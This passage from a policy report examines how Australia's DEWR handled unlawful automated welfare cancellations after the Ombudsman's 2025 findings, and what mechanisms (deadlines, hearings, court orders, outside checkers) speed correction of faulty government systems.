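The restart also came before a safeguard that Parliament had ordered. The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023, but deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry reported in July 2023 to keep it consistent with new government-wide rules on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR accepted his recommendation in August 2025 and consulted the public on a draft in September 2026. At the end of October, four and a half years after the act took effect, it was still considering the feedback.

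### What a count of recommendations leaves out

Audit offices often track whether agencies have carried out their recommendations. In one count from Lithuania, 68 of the 286 recommendations being monitored (about 24%) were late. Such figures help put pressure on the slowest agencies, but the other 218 recommendations hadn't necessarily been carried out. A recommendation also counts as "not late" if it isn't due yet or if the agency has managed to extend its deadline.

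A simple count also gives every recommendation the same weight. Five of the seven in the Ombudsman's first report show the problem:

| Recommendation of August 2025 | DEWR's reply | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cancellations for persistent failures on hold until the errors are fixed | Accepted | Still on hold |
| Issue the Digital Protections Framework | Accepted | Draft |
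| Clarify each agency's role when preparing legislation | Accepted | Joint protocol in place |
| Train decision-makers every year | Accepted | Mandatory annual training in place |
| Plan how to find errors and remedy them | Accepted | Invitations to claim compensation due to go out in batches |

DEWR would get full marks in a count of accepted recommendations, but a count of completed work would include only the protocol and the training, which matter but don't pay anyone. Duggan describes the department as "maintaining" its annual training, so some of the credit for training may be for something it already did.

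In the housing case, an auditor might make ten recommendations, nine about manuals and meetings and one about the rule that underpays 10,000 tenants. If the agency carried out only those nine, a tracker would show 90% completion, but all the tenants would still receive €100 too little.

Trackers seldom show who decided that a recommendation was complete. If the operator reports its own progress and the audit office records it without checking, the number of recommendations marked complete reflects only the operator's opinion. Trackers also can't include faults that nobody has made a recommendation about. DEWR's section 42AM cancellations could have affected hundreds of thousands of people, but neither of the Ombudsman's reports was mainly about them.

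A more useful tracker would have a row for each fault and a column for each of the five events. Each cell would give the date, the number of people still affected and the name of whoever confirmed the event. For the cancellations that began in April 2022, the second column would contain 4 July 2024. The columns for repair and independent testing would be empty, and the last would show that 604 of 964 people had been paid as of December 2025. A member of parliament could use that row to decide what to ask about next.

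### What speeds correction up

Deadlines seem to matter a great deal, judging by how the department carried out the two halves of the 2022 act. Parliament set no date for the Digital Protections Framework, and the department still hadn't issued it in October 2026. In August the department announced a date for restarting the penalties, and it restarted them on that day. One case can't prove that a statutory deadline would have produced the framework sooner, but a deadline would have made the delay a clear breach much earlier. Without one, the Ombudsman had to argue that an agency head should carry out such a duty as soon as reasonably practicable.

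A deadline can also do damage if it rushes a repair. An operator that has to repair complicated software within 30 days may introduce a new fault, as DEWR did even without a deadline. Stopping the harmful output is usually simpler and more urgent, so the law could give an operator a few days to stop penalties that are probably unlawful and months to repair the software.

Duties to reply produce quick responses but achieve little on their own. Services Australia received the Ombudsman's draft report on 30 June 2025, had three weeks to respond, and accepted all the recommendations that concerned it. The Dutch rule that gives ministers four weeks to respond to reviews of large IT projects has the same weakness, since a minister can comply by sending a letter. A duty to reply would be stronger if the reply had to give a date for each remaining event and name the official responsible.

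Parliamentary hearings force an operator to produce facts by a set date. In February 2025, almost eight months after the unannounced pause, the secretary's statement to the Senate committee included the figure of 964 people. DEWR paused two more kinds of penalty within the next two weeks. The hearing may not have caused those pauses, because the Ombudsman had announced his investigation earlier that month and the department's own reviews were under way. According to the Shepparton News, Duggan also had to explain to a Senate committee why the repairs would take so long. Senators can return to the subject at later hearings, but they depend on the department for the numbers, and other scandals also take up their time.

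DEWR now keeps a public page with its statements and the status of each penalty. This improves on its silence in July 2024, and it let welfare groups prepare for the restart. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre published a guide to recipients' rights in the same week. But the department writes the page, so it includes only what the department chooses to announce.

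Binding orders are the most reliable way to stop an operator that doesn't want to stop, as Robodebt showed. But somebody has to go to court to get one, and a person who has just lost her income is badly placed to do so. A court also rules only on the provision in front of it, so an order against the cancellations of 2022 might have let those under section 42AM continue, just as DEWR's first pause did. One remedy would be to let the Ombudsman take an unresolved finding to court, so that the case didn't depend on an individual claimant.

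Outsiders have their best chance to insist on a tested repair when the operator wants to restart a system, because they can seek to make the repair a condition of restarting. In this case the operator kept control of that condition. Duggan wrote that the paused provisions would resume only once he was satisfied that they would work lawfully. Even the Ombudsman's recommendation left that judgement to the secretary. Swiss Post, by contrast, opened its redesigned voting system to outside experts before trials resumed.

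An outside checker for the remaining cancellations could begin with invented cases based on the statute, including a person who misses a morning appointment and turns up in the afternoon. The software should stop and wait for an official to decide. Once cancellations restart, the checker could read a random sample of real decisions and the reasons recorded for them. If officials had cancelled all of the first 200 payments and given the same one-line reason each time, they would probably be exercising no more discretion than the old software did. In that case, the checker should have the authority to pause the cancellations again.
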